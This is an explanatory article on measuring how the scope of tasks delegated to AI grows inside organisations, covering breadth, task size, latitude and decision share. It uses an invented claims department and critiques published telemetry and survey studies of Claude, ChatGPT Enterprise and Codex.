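# Measuring how the scope of tasks delegated to AI widens inside organisations over time

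## Delegation, tasks and the records that show them

Organisations that adopt AI systems commonly start by giving them narrow tasks and later give them larger ones that call for judgment. Delegation means giving an AI system a piece of work to carry out, whether or not a person checks it afterwards, and the scope of delegation is what an organisation has handed over. Since 2025, AI companies and university researchers have published measurements of how people delegate work to AI, many of them drawn from records of what users ask AI systems to do. Changes in scope matter to anyone who has to answer for the work, because an organisation can move in small steps from using AI for drafting to letting it make decisions, without anyone having chosen that outcome.

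### An invented claims department

In an invented example, an insurance claims department has 40 staff who handle household and motor claims. In the first year, an AI system summarises claim files for them. In the second, it also proposes a settlement for each claim, which a claims handler accepts, changes or rejects. In the third, it pays claims below $500 without waiting for a handler.

The AI does more in the third year than in the first, but "more" can mean an increase in any of four dimensions, each of which can grow without the others.

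| Dimension of scope | What it describes | A change in the invented department that raises it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | How many kinds of task, and how many job functions, the organisation delegates | The AI begins to summarise medical bills and repair invoices as well as claim files |
| Task size | How long a delegated task would take an experienced person without AI | The AI summarises a 600-page flood file, two days' reading for a person, where it used to get 20-page files |
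| Latitude | How much the AI settles or does by itself within a task before a person steps in | The AI writes to claimants for missing documents unprompted, where it used to ask a handler before each letter |
| Decision share | The fraction of the meaningful decisions in a piece of work that the AI makes | Handlers stop working out a figure of their own and accept the proposed one |

Decision share is the least obvious of these. Suppose that a claim in the invented department involves four meaningful decisions: whether the policy covers the loss, who is liable, how much to pay, and whether to send the file to a fraud investigator. As long as handlers calculate their own figure and use the AI's proposal as a cross-check, the AI makes none of the four. In a busy winter they begin to accept the proposed figure as it stands, and the AI's share goes to one in four. Nobody has touched the software.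 It does the same tasks, of the same size, and stops at the same point, and the handler still has the formal right to set the amount. (Two careful people might of course list three decisions, or six, so any such fraction depends on an agreed list.)

The small payments in the third year show another way the dimensions can diverge. A claim for a $200 bicycle might take an experienced handler 15 minutes. If the AI starts paying thousands of these claims, the average size of its tasks can fall in the same year that it starts to move money by itself, and a manager who tracked only task size would conclude that delegation had shrunk.

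### Judgment-heavy work

Some tasks are harder to delegate responsibly than others of the same length. Work is judgment-heavy if it is hard to specify in advance, allows many acceptable results and is hard to verify. O*NET OnLine's *Claims Adjusters, Examiners, and Investigators* page lists 29 tasks that can be used to try out this definition. O*NET OnLine is the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks, and studies of AI at work very often take their lists of tasks from it.

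One of the 29 tasks is entering payments, reserves (money set aside for open claims) and new claims on the computer system. A supervisor in the invented department can write the instructions on one page, each field has one right entry, and anyone with the file can check the result in a minute. The task meets no part of the definition, no matter how many hours the department spends on it.

Negotiating settlements, or recommending litigation when negotiation fails, is also on the list and meets every part of the definition. No instruction sheet covers what to offer an angry claimant who has a half-convincing engineer's report and might sue. Settlements of $7,000 and $8,500 might both be defensible. Once the claimant has signed, nobody can tell from the file whether a different offer would have been better.

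Much of the department's work falls between looking up a price and negotiating. The phrase "settle claims" covers both proposing a settlement for a cracked windscreen, which is close to a price lookup, and proposing one for a back injury, which is close to negotiation. Real claims adjusters describe a similar mixture in survey answers on O*NET OnLine: 63% say repeating the same tasks is extremely important in their job, and 57% report a lot of freedom to make decisions.

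### Four layers of exposure

Economists who study AI and work usually speak of exposure, meaning how far AI reaches into the tasks of an occupation. They have used the word for quite different things. Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, sort the existing measures into layers and add one of their own, which makes four, each lying roughly inside the one before:

- capability exposure: what AI could technically do
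- availability exposure: what existing tools make usable
- observed exposure: what workers actually use AI for
- delegated exposure: what workers have committed to AI by building it into a workflow

In the invented department, a model may be able to assess roof damage from photographs well before the insurer's software offers that function. Once it does, some handlers try it on a few claims. The department reaches the innermost layer only when it sets up a routine that sends every roof photograph to the model. Delegated exposure is therefore narrower than delegation as defined above. A handler who once asks a chatbot to summarise a file has delegated that summary without committing to do so again.

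This is also why a chat log is weak evidence of commitment. Lee and colleagues point out that a task may span several sessions, that a session may mix several tasks, and that typing a prompt takes so little effort that the same entry could come from idle curiosity or daily reliance. They instead used skill files, documents in which a user tells an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step work towards a goal) what to do and when. They collected about 888,000 work-related skill files from public pages of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Software converted each file's description into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and they computed how similar each description was to about 18,000 task statements. They then averaged the scores within each of 748 occupations, giving more weight to the tasks that matter most in the job.

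The resulting index tracks measures of capability more closely than conversational use. Among occupations that require a master's degree or more, it falls as pay rises. Lee and colleagues suggest that such work may be hard to specify in advance or that professionals may choose not to codify it, but their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. If the work is hard to specify, skill files are a poor place to look for delegation of judgment-heavy tasks, since people would delegate them case by case in conversation.

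A public skill file shows that somebody wrote instructions, but not that anybody runs them, and a file that resembles a claims adjuster's task may not have been written by one. Most contributors are technically skilled early adopters. The same idea works better within a single organisation, because managers can inspect their own configurations. In the invented department, the date someone set the $500 payment limit, and any date someone raised it, would be close to the strongest possible evidence of delegation.

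### How a telemetry study works

Many of the published figures on actual use come from usage telemetry, the records that software automatically keeps of what its users and the AI do. A prominent example is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports by Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. To illustrate it, suppose a handler in the invented department pastes a water-damage claim into Claude and asks whether the policy covers it.

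Handa and colleagues sampled one million conversations from the Free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, all from the week of 16 to 23 December 2024. They excluded business customers, so the handler's question could enter the sample only through a personal account. For the January edition of the index, *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) sampled one million consumer conversations and one million records from its API, the interface through which firms connect Claude to their own software. Each API record holds one request and one reply, with no link to the previous request. An automated routine that reads a claim, proposes a figure and then pays could therefore appear as three unrelated records. Both studies used about a week of data; by the June edition, Anthropic (2026) had moved to continuous sampling.

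A classifier then reads each conversation and assigns it a label or score. In the index the classifier is Claude itself, answering a fixed question. It starts with whether the conversation possibly involves an occupational task, which is a loose test: Handa and colleagues found that 23% of the conversations that passed it were not for work. Another question concerns the form of the exchange, with five possible answers:

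- directive: the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth
- feedback loop: the user mostly passes back results, such as error messages
- task iteration: the user and Claude refine something together
- learning: the user wants an explanation
- validation: the user wants a check of finished work

Directive and feedback-loop conversations together make up the automation share, the fraction of conversations in which the user hands over a task with little further input. The rest count as augmentation. The handler's question could be labelled either directive or learning, and such borderline cases are one source of noise. Human raters reviewed 150 conversations and judged Claude's label the best available in 90.7% of them.

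The January edition added more labels, including an estimate of how long a person would need to do the task without AI and a score from 1 to 5 for the AI's autonomy. These correspond roughly to task size and latitude. Anthropic distinguishes autonomy from automation with the example of translating a paragraph into French, where the user hands over the whole task but Claude has little to decide. Building a website leaves Claude much more to decide. The company compared the new classifiers with a human researcher's ratings on a small set of transcripts, and vouches for the direction of the scores but not their exact values. None of the labels measures the decision share, which depends on what the user does after reading the answer.

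The next step matches the conversation to a task in O*NET. The database has too many task statements to fit into one prompt, so Handa and colleagues had Claude arrange them in a tree with 12 branches at the top, 474 below those and 19,530 tasks at the bottom. Claude picks a branch, then a smaller branch, then a task. The handler's question should be matched to the task of examining claims forms and other records to determine coverage. In another hand check of 150 conversations, raters found the choice acceptable in 95.3% of cases at the top level, 91.3% in the middle and 86% at the bottom, which means about one conversation in seven was matched to the wrong task.

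Even a correct match leaves out a good deal. It describes the conversation, not the person, so a policyholder with a wet carpet who asks the same question as a handler gets the handler's label. It also doesn't show how big the task was. As Anthropic notes, "debugging" can mean fixing a small error or reworking an entire codebase. Another of the adjusters' 29 tasks, "Pay and process claims within designated authority level", would fit the invented department's AI equally well whether its limit was $500 or $50,000. The catalogue also goes out of date. According to O*NET OnLine's *Updates*, the adjusters' task list dates from 2022, and it has no entry for reviewing settlements that an AI has proposed, which is a large part of the invented handlers' work by the second year.

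Software aggregates the results before anyone studies them, so that no individual is visible. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool that does this. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details, the software groups similar conversations and discards groups that are too small, a model describes each remaining group, and a last pass deletes any description that still contains private information. The tool recovered the right category 94% of the time on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics the researchers knew in advance. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no group with private data. These test results are not a mathematical guarantee, and aggregation may not remove the privacy risk altogether. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), by outside researchers, probes the tool's defences. Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights, and in spring 2026 it let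 three outside institutions run their own studies with it.

Aggregation removes detail. Handa and colleagues dropped every task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts, so the figures can omit work that people have only just begun to delegate. Tamkin and colleagues also treat anything that would identify a small organisation as private. A public index like this can cover claims work in general, but the invented department would have to analyse its own logs to learn what it delegates.

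Finally, the researchers repeat the procedure and compare the results. Anthropic's *Economic Research* lists the fifth edition of the index, which uses data from February 2026, and the June edition followed. A difference between two editions reflects a change in delegation only to the extent that the users, the products and the classifier have stayed comparable.

### What people can report and logs cannot

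A log of the invented handler's conversation ends with Claude's answer, so it does not show whether the handler then looked up the policy, pasted the answer into a letter or ignored it. Handa and colleagues name this as a limit of their data, and Anthropic gives it as a reason for interviewing users as well.

Surveys also provide users' occupations. For the June edition, Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 users to samples of their sessions. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for 4% of sessions. Managers apparently use Claude mostly for things other than managing, so inferring occupations from task labels would greatly undercount them.

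The volume of use also does not measure importance. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions, and data analysis accounted for 33.7% of them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). But the scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data above data analysis in importance to results.

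Logs show even less about changes in the organisation itself. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and usage logs do not record jobs that a company never advertises. Many of the most valuable uses had involved redesigning roles around the AI. Interviews can uncover such effects and the reasons for them, but a sample of 58 companies, all customers of one AI developer, cannot show how common the effects are.

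Telemetry is more reliable than surveys where people's memory and self-knowledge are weak. It records each request when it happens, across millions of conversations, whereas a handler who says "I always check the figure" is giving an impression of months of work. Survey samples also have biases. Anthropic's June survey left out anyone with fewer than five sessions, which tilts the answers towards regular users. Respondents said AI could do a larger share of their tasks than appears in usage data for their occupations. This does not necessarily mean they exaggerated, since the usage data only cover what people already do with Claude.

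Some studies combine the methods within one workplace. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) draws on a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, 53 long interviews and internal records from Claude Code, its programming agent. The invented department could also join its AI logs to its claims system, which holds the proposed amount, the amount paid, the time between the two and the approver's name. It would still have to ask the handlers what they did in that time.

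## How many kinds of work are handed over

The two common ways to count kinds of work can lead to opposite conclusions about whether delegation has widened, even though breadth should be the easiest dimension of scope to measure because it only requires counting.

### Coverage and concentration

Coverage is the share of an occupation's tasks that turn up in records of AI use:

> coverage = tasks of the occupation seen in AI use ÷ all tasks listed for the occupation

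If 6 of the 29 tasks that O*NET lists for claims adjusters appear in the records, coverage is 6/29, or 21%. To get a single figure for the whole economy, Anthropic reports the share of occupations with coverage of at least 25%.

Concentration is the share of all use that goes to the most common tasks. The usual cut-off is ten:

> top-ten share = conversations about the ten most common tasks ÷ all conversations

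A falling top-ten share means people spread their use more evenly across tasks. Suppose a manager in the hypothetical claims department lists eight kinds of task and counts 1,000 AI conversations in each of three seasons. Because the list is so short, the top two tasks stand in for the top ten.

| Kind of task (invented figures) | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising claim files | 700 | 400 | 690 |
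| Drafting letters | 200 | 300 | 200 |
| Checking what a policy covers | 60 | 200 | 50 |
| Summarising repair invoices | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Proposing settlements | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Choosing files for a fraud investigator | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Interviewing claimants | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negotiating settlements | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Coverage** | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| **Top-two share** | 90% | 70% | 89% |

Between spring and summer, the handlers spread their use more evenly across the same four kinds of task, so the top-two share drops by 20 points while coverage stays the same. The drop alone would look like AI spreading through the department. In autumn, the handlers start asking for settlement proposals and for advice on suspicious files. Coverage jumps, and the top-two share returns almost to its spring level. The 20 new conversations in autumn matter more to the question of who makes the decisions than the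 hundreds that shifted between existing tasks in summer.

Handa and colleagues' minimum of 15 conversations per task would also remove those 20 conversations from the autumn data, because neither new kind of task reaches it, so measured coverage would still be 50%.

Coverage has a further weakness: a task that comes up a few times a year counts as much as one that fills the working day. In the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic tried to correct for this with a measure it calls effective AI coverage:

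> effective coverage = sum, over the tasks seen, of (share of working time × AI's success rate)

Only two of the nine tasks of data entry workers appear in Claude conversations, a coverage of 22%. Yet their effective coverage is among the highest of all occupations, because one of the two, reading and entering data from source documents, takes up most of their time and Claude usually succeeds at it. Half of microbiologists' tasks appear, but their effective coverage is lower because the laboratory work that takes longest is missing. Adjusting for time and success makes the measure depend partly on Claude's own estimates of both. It also shifts the measure away from delegation, towards how much of a job AI could do successfully.

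### Why the two measures disagreed in the Economic Index

The ten most common tasks' share of Claude.ai conversations rose from 21% in January 2025 to 23% in August and 24% in November. The November sample contained more than 3,000 different work tasks, and one of them, modifying software to correct errors, accounted for 6% of conversations. Anthropic reported in the March edition that the top-ten share had fallen to 19% in February 2026. Use had therefore become much more varied when measured by concentration, but coverage hardly changed, as the share of occupations with at least a quarter of their tasks seen barely moved from 49% over the same three months.

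Part of the explanation is how Anthropic computes the 49%. A task counts as seen if it appeared in any edition so far, so an occupation with 20 tasks passes the threshold once five of them have appeared, even if they did so in five different editions. The figure therefore cannot fall, even if people take work back from AI. It also tends to rise as samples accumulate, because rare tasks get another chance to appear each time. Some of the increase from 36% in the first edition presumably came about in this way. This effect had mostly ended by February, when almost every task in the new sample had already appeared in an earlier one.

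The top-ten share also fell for other reasons, few of which involve organisations handing over new kinds of work. Programmers were moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code, whose traffic Anthropic counts under its API. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on holiday, and personal use rose from 35% to 42% as casual users signed up. Work therefore made up at most 46% of conversations in both samples. Questions about sports results and home maintenance spread the conversations over more categories without widening the range of work people delegated.

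On the API, by contrast, the top-ten share rose from 28% in August 2025 to 32% in November and 33% in February. This is also inconclusive, because Claude Code splits a programming job into many small requests and the classifier labels each one separately, so the same job can be counted in several task categories. According to Anthropic, this is why concentration on the API stayed roughly flat despite the influx of coding.

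Pooling different kinds of users can lower concentration even if nobody changes how they use AI. If the invented department's motor team used AI only for repair invoices and its household team only for letters, each team's most common task would account for 100% of its use. If the teams were of equal size, the figure for both together would be 50%. A similar effect may explain why the top-ten share in the February data was 20.7% among people who had signed up at least six months earlier and 22.2% among newer users, but only 19% for everyone together. This is possible if the two groups have different top-ten tasks. The small gap between the groups is weak evidence that people widen their use with experience, since those who signed up early and stayed may have had more varied work to begin with.

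### ChatGPT Enterprise: wider use or heavier use?

Consumer data cannot show whether delegation widens inside an organisation, because they don't follow any organisation over time. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, get closer. They studied ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of the chatbot ChatGPT that companies buy from its developer, OpenAI, and administer centrally. Three of the five authors work at OpenAI and the other two were paid contractors. Each of their results rests on one of four samples:

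- organisations that adopted the product between January 2024 and March 2026, for the growth of use
- 1,764 organisations with usable job titles, and 17.4 million messages, for who uses it
- 973 of those organisations, and 8.7 million messages sorted by a classifier into 60 kinds of task, for what they use it for
- 417 US public companies matched with financial data, for which firms adopt it

The headline figure is a sevenfold increase in output tokens, the fragments of text that a model generates, between June 2025 and March 2026. In organisations that had adopted the product by June 2025, output grew about fourfold. If total output in June 2025 is set at 1, it rose by 6, and these organisations account for 3 of that, or about half of the growth.

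This is strong evidence of heavier use, but a token count is a weak measure of how many kinds of work are handed over. It rises when more employees log in, when each asks more often, or when the model writes longer answers to the same questions. The invented handlers could quadruple their output tokens by asking for two-page summaries instead of half-page ones.

The timing of the growth also gives some reason for doubt. Use accelerated in early 2026 among all groups of adopters at once, whether they had bought the product recently or long before. Chatterji and colleagues infer that something was affecting customers in general, beyond the normal expansion that follows adoption. If firms were mainly finding new kinds of work for AI one after another, growth would more likely depend on how long each had owned the product.

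Six months after adoption, use had reached many parts of the organisation. At the average firm, engineers and other technical staff made up about 11% of weekly active users, and executives, founders and partners made up 9%. Finance and accounting made up about 5%, marketing and communications about 5%, and sales about 4%. By seniority, managers and directors were the largest identified group, at 24%. Early-career workers and trainees made up 7% but were the most intensive users, sending eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user in the same firm.

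These percentages are shares of ChatGPT users, and the researchers did not know how many employees each group had. If executives are 9% of active users, they would be more likely than other staff to use ChatGPT if they made up 3% of employees, but less likely if they made up 15%. The shares fall well short of 100% because many users had missing or unclear job titles.

Users also delegated a wide range of tasks. In a given week, more than half of active users had ChatGPT help with documentation or technical writing, and nearly half with technical digital work. Large shares asked about planning, legal matters, data analysis, or finance and tax. Most messages, however, went to a few kinds of task. Many users asked for help with legal and regulatory work, for example, but it accounted for relatively few messages, so it would rank much lower by message volume than by number of users.

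None of this shows that the range of tasks widened, because Chatterji and colleagues measured tasks only once, in the 26th week after each organisation adopted the product. The growth figures cannot show it either, and they come from a group of organisations that hardly overlaps with the group whose tasks were measured. The fourfold growth comes from organisations that had adopted the product by June 2025. The task classifier was available only from 30 October 2025, so organisations whose tasks it classified in their 26th week must have adopted the product around May 2025 or later.

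To find out whether use had widened, researchers would have to apply the same classifier to the same organisations in, say, weeks 4, 26 and 52, and count the kinds of task each time. A single company can do this now with its own logs. Chatterji and colleagues list changes in task mix as future work.

### Codex: from engineers to lawyers

Codex, OpenAI's agent, was built for programming, but people also use it to draft documents and analyse data. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) tracked Codex use over time, which makes their evidence on job functions stronger than a single snapshot. They too are OpenAI staff and paid contractors. They compared three populations, using automated classifiers so that no researcher read the messages. The figures below are for June 2026 and cover people who used ChatGPT or Codex in the preceding 28 days.

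| Population | Share of active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals (personal plans, free and paid) | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisational users (Business and Enterprise plans) | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own workers | almost all | 99.8% |

The number of weekly active Codex users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026, fastest among people who are not developers. Johnston and colleagues used a classifier to label each user as a developer, a general knowledge worker or a personal user, based on what that person mostly asked for. In a check against the job titles of a small sample of employees, it labelled over 90% of engineers as developers and over 90% of sales staff as knowledge workers. But the researchers based the labels on use in the 30 days before 11 June and applied them to earlier months as well. A programmer who had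 gradually moved from coding to writing memos with Codex would count as a knowledge worker throughout, so the growth curves cannot show individuals widening their use.

In outside organisations, Codex's share of output tokens within a job function depends heavily on the averaging method. The average engineer produced 26.8% of their output tokens with Codex, about five times the share at the start of the year, but Codex accounted for 88.3% of all engineers' tokens combined. For legal staff the two figures were 1.9% and 17.6%.

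The agent's share of tokens can be averaged across handlers or calculated for the whole team, and both figures are correct. Suppose that nine of ten handlers use only a chatbot, for 1,000 tokens each, and the tenth uses only an agent, for 91,000. The agent's share is 10% for the average handler and 91% for the team. The 10% is the better measure of how many people have changed how they work. The 91% measures how much of the machine-written text comes from the agent, and one enthusiast can produce nearly all of that text.

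Codex use spread quickly within OpenAI. In January 2026, engineers were already using Codex for more than half of their AI use, while legal and recruiting staff hardly used it. Codex's share of AI use among legal and recruiting staff rose to about 20% by early April and roughly 75% within another month. By June, Codex accounted for more than 90% of AI use in almost every department, and the median employee in a legal role was generating 13 times as many output tokens across ChatGPT and Codex as in November 2025.

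Few organisations are as well suited to adopting an AI agent as OpenAI. Staff know the models well and have no usage limits, and the company ran training sessions and regular feedback rounds during those months to get Codex adopted across departments. The episode shows how quickly an agent can spread from technical to non-technical functions when management wants it to, but it does not predict how quickly one would spread at an insurer, for example.

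The rising share also does not clearly show that the work itself widened, because it measures a change of tool. If a lawyer switches from ChatGPT to Codex to draft contract clauses, their share goes from 0% to 100% without their handing over any new kind of task. An agent can do more by itself than a chatbot, so the switch may still matter for latitude, but measuring breadth requires evidence about the tasks.

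Johnston and colleagues report the kinds of work people delegated in the 28 days before 11 June. In all three populations, most use was tied to software. Organisational users concentrated on coding, while OpenAI's staff also delegated more research and business work, including planning, recruiting and sales. In outside organisations, sales, marketing and recruiting staff often used Codex to produce documents and similar material. The researchers conclude from such differences that the scope of agentic work expands as adoption deepens. That may well be right, but they compared different groups of people in a single period. OpenAI employs many researchers and recruiters, and a workforce with more varied jobs will delegate more varied work even if no individual's range has grown. Comparing the same legal team's tasks in April and in June would give much better evidence.

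One series in the study does track a form of commitment over time. Codex users can run skills, which work like the skill files on GitHub. The share of weekly active users who ran at least one rose from 5.4% on 1 March 2026 to 26.6% on 11 June. Within OpenAI, it reached 96.2%. Some skills come preinstalled, such as one for generating images, and running one of those is weak evidence that a person has built AI into a workflow. Growth came especially from plugins, which bundle skills with connections to other software, and from custom skills, which users or their organisations write for their own procedures. In the invented department, a new custom skill for choosing which claims to refer to a fraud investigator would be worth noticing even if it ran only twice a week.

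### What the GitHub skill files show about occupations

Public skill files allow a comparison across nearly the whole range of occupations, which company data seldom do. The index that Lee and colleagues built from them starts with 3.8 million files collected in July 2026, of which 887,568 remained after they removed duplicates, files not in English, files unrelated to work and others they could not use. The formula combines each O*NET task's similarity to these files with its importance in the job:

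> index of an occupation = sum, over its tasks, of (importance of the task × average similarity to all skill files)

The importance weights add up to one, so a longer task list does not raise an occupation's score. Computer programmers score highest, at 0.191, followed by software testers and management analysts. Oral surgeons score lowest, at 0.041. The scores are meaningful only as a ranking, so 0.191 does not mean that people have delegated 19% of programming.

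The formula averages over all the skill files, so a task scores well if it resembles skill files in general, most of which come from technically minded people. This is weaker evidence than Lee and colleagues suggest when they read a high score as a sign that existing files cover an occupation's tasks well. Suppose that 1,000 people had each published an excellent skill for examining claims, with a similarity of 0.9, in place of 1,000 files with a similarity of 0.1. The task's average would rise by only 0.8 × 1,000 ÷ 887,568, or about 0.0009, on a scale that runs from 0.04 to 0.19. Counting the tasks that have at least a few closely matching files would come closer to measuring coverage, and would be far more sensitive to new kinds of delegated work.

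Lee and colleagues related the index to pay and education in 681 occupations, holding constant how far available AI tools could speed up the work. Among occupations that typically require a bachelor's degree, those that pay twice as much have an index about 0.025 higher. Among occupations that typically require a master's degree or more, those that pay twice as much have an index about 0.013 lower. For comparison, the middle half of all occupations lies between 0.09 and 0.12. The same reversal appeared when Lee and colleagues rebuilt the index from about 53,000 skills on a separate marketplace, so it does not come from a quirk of GitHub.

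Files collected in later years could help show whether such work is hard to specify or professionals choose not to codify it, the two explanations Lee and colleagues offer. If the gap narrows as agents improve, the work was probably hard to specify, but if the gap persists, it becomes more likely that professionals are choosing not to codify it.

The low scores may also partly reflect manual work. Five of the 20 lowest-scoring occupations are oral surgeons, podiatrists, prosthodontists, dermatologists and general dentists. These jobs require long training and pay well, but they involve working on patients by hand, so their task descriptions have little in common with a file about formatting spreadsheets. Controlling for the availability of AI tools should remove part of this effect, but perhaps not all. It would help to repeat the analysis for desk jobs alone before concluding that highly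 paid professionals resist delegating judgment.

### What users think AI could do

In the survey in the June edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic asked the roughly 9,700 Claude users in its linked sample what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own today, and what share they expected it to be able to do in 12 months. They chose from five bands ranging from "almost none" to "nearly all". Close to six in ten picked a higher band for next year than for today, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then.

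Across occupations, the answers for today exceed observed use but fall short of what a language model could do in theory. One reason for the gap with observed use is that few people do every task in their occupation. In the invented department, a handler might do only 12 of the 29 tasks on O*NET's list and think that AI could manage six of them. The handler would answer 50%. If the same six tasks appear in Anthropic's data, the observed figure for the occupation is six of the 29, or 21%. That 29-point gap would not mean there was an unused opportunity to delegate.

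The question is about what AI could do, so even an accurate answer does not measure delegation. The sample also leans heavily towards people likely to give high answers. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, and 12% were women. Answers also rose with a person's automation share. People who hand over whole tasks may have learned from doing so what AI can do, or they may have believed from the start that it could do them.

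Respondents with at least 15 years of work experience estimated the share of tasks that AI can do today at about 10 percentage points lower than respondents in their first year did. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often named work that needs judgment, awareness of context and reasoning about the situation at hand. This fits the idea that some senior work is hard to specify, and so lends a little support to the first of Lee and colleagues' explanations. The support is limited because experience is not the same as pay or an advanced degree, and because people have an interest in believing that their own expertise is hard to replace.

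Expectations for the coming year hardly varied. Respondents in occupations where AI already does a lot expected about the same increase as those in occupations where it does little, so the answers are of little use for predicting which kinds of work an organisation will hand over next.

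## How large the delegated tasks are

People can delegate larger pieces of the same kinds of work without changing the number of task types. Task size is harder to measure than breadth because usually nobody has timed a person doing the same task by hand. Researchers therefore ask a language model to estimate how long a person would need.

### How a model estimates human time

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) includes the full prompt for one such classifier. Claude reads a conversation and estimates how many hours a competent professional would need to do what the AI did, assuming they already have the skills, tools and relevant background. It writes a few sentences of reasoning and then gives a number.

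Johnston and colleagues asked gpt-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, a similar question about Codex: how many minutes of hands-on work would an experienced human need to complete the user's request? The estimate excludes waiting time and the agent's running time. Because it is based on the request, an eight-hour job counts as eight hours even if Codex does it badly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead counted work that the user rejected or abandoned as zero in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026).

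The Codex rule suits a measure of scope, because handing over a job is delegation whether or not the job succeeds. METR's rule is better for estimating how much work the AI got done. The choice matters most for large tasks, because AI fails at them more often. In Anthropic's API records from November 2025, Claude succeeded, by its own assessment, at around 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and roughly 45% of those that would take five hours or more.

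One way to test a classifier is to reword its question and see whether the answers change. Anthropic tried several wordings on 1,800 conversations each, and the answers correlated at 0.89 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect correlation. In *AgentTime* (2026), replacing "a skilled human professional" with "a human expert" changed two models' estimates by only about 3%. These results are reassuring but only weak evidence of accuracy, because a model that doubled the length of every job would also pass this test.

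Comparing estimates with recorded times is much more informative. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimate the length of 1,000 software jobs from the issue trackers of open-source projects, for which developers had logged their hours. Claude's ranking of the jobs by length had a correlation of 0.44 with the true ranking, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own advance estimates. Anthropic's conclusion that Claude is only slightly worse than the developers holds for the ranking, but the gap was much wider for the durations themselves, where the correlations were 0.46 and 0.67 on a logarithmic scale. Claude was at a disadvantage because it saw only the title and description of each job, while the developers knew the code. In normal use it reads a whole conversation, so the test doesn't directly show how accurate its estimates are there.

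Johnston and colleagues checked their classifier on 1,000 puzzles from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Its estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and were generally longer, as one would expect since the solvers were competitive programmers. But a self-contained puzzle has little in common with a day of office work, so the check gives hardly any evidence of whether the classifier can tell a six-hour job from a ten-hour one.

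### Where the estimates go wrong

In the test on software jobs, Claude overestimated the length of short tasks and underestimated that of long ones. If the Codex classifier has the same tendency, too many requests pass a one-hour threshold and too few pass an eight-hour threshold. A constant bias distorts a trend less. If a model doubled every duration, its "one-hour" series would actually count requests of at least half an hour, but a rise in the series would still reflect a real increase in those requests.

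METR compared its model judge with 34 estimates by its own staff, and the two were usually within a factor of two or three of each other. The judge's figure was longer in most cases, for several reasons:

- People tend to do work they specialise in, and they do it faster than the generic "experienced software engineer" in the prompt.
- The judge tends to assume success when a user simply leaves without complaining.
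- It reads each transcript separately, so it can miss that one session is a second attempt at a job that failed in another.
- Agents break work into small steps that a person would skip.

METR also found that some of the work would not have existed without AI. One staff member reviewed eight code changes and judged that three and a half of them, which accounted for 47% of the estimated time, would never have been made. In the hypothetical claims department, a handler might ask for a 40-page history of a claim because asking takes little effort. The classifier would record this as a day of human work, even though nobody would have done it without AI.

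Comparing averages from different publications can also mislead. Anthropic put the average task on Claude.ai at 1.4 hours in its November 2025 study and at 3.1 hours in the January edition of its index. The two publications used different methods, so the gap is not evidence that tasks doubled in size over a few weeks. The earlier study took the median for each O*NET task before averaging, which reduces the influence of very long conversations, and the sample and the prompt also changed somewhat.

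### Codex: larger requests, or more of them?

In their study of Codex, Johnston and colleagues report the share of active individual users who sent at least one request above a given size in a month.

| Estimated human time for the largest request | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Over one hour | 35.4% | 70.2% |
| Over eight hours | 2.1% | 25.6% |

The figures come from a random 0.1% of individual accounts whose owners allow OpenAI to train models on their data. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes the estimates as directional rather than exact.

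The sample contains no Business or Enterprise accounts, so it may not describe organisations at all. People who handle confidential files are presumably less likely to allow training on them. An individual can also ask for a complete game or app in one message, whereas an employee often has to change one part of an existing system, with limited permissions and a colleague reviewing the result. But companies also have bigger projects to delegate, so it is hard to guess whether the figures for organisations would be higher or lower.

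"At least one" is also a treacherous statistic, because it rises when people simply use the tool more. Suppose that in the invented claims department one request in 200, or 0.5%, concerns a file that would take a person more than eight hours. The chance that a handler sends at least one such request in a month is:

> chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − 0.005)^(number of requests)

This comes to 22% for a handler who sends 50 requests a month and 87% for one who sends 400. If every handler in the department went from 50 to 400, the share delegating a day-long task would roughly quadruple, with no change in the kind of requests they send.

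The same formula can test whether heavier use could account for the Codex figures. If all users were alike, requests per user would have to grow 2.8-fold to produce the increase at one hour but about 14-fold to produce the one at eight hours, so no single growth rate fits both. But users differ. If 30% of them never send a long request, for example, the one-hour share would level off near 70% however much use grew. Even so, multiplying everyone's requests by some factor cannot multiply the share of users above a threshold by more than that factor, so the rise in the eight-hour share from 2.1% to 25.6% would still require at least twelve times as many requests per user within five months. Because that is such a large increase, individual users probably did start to send a higher proportion of very large requests, though the size of that change can't be determined from these figures.

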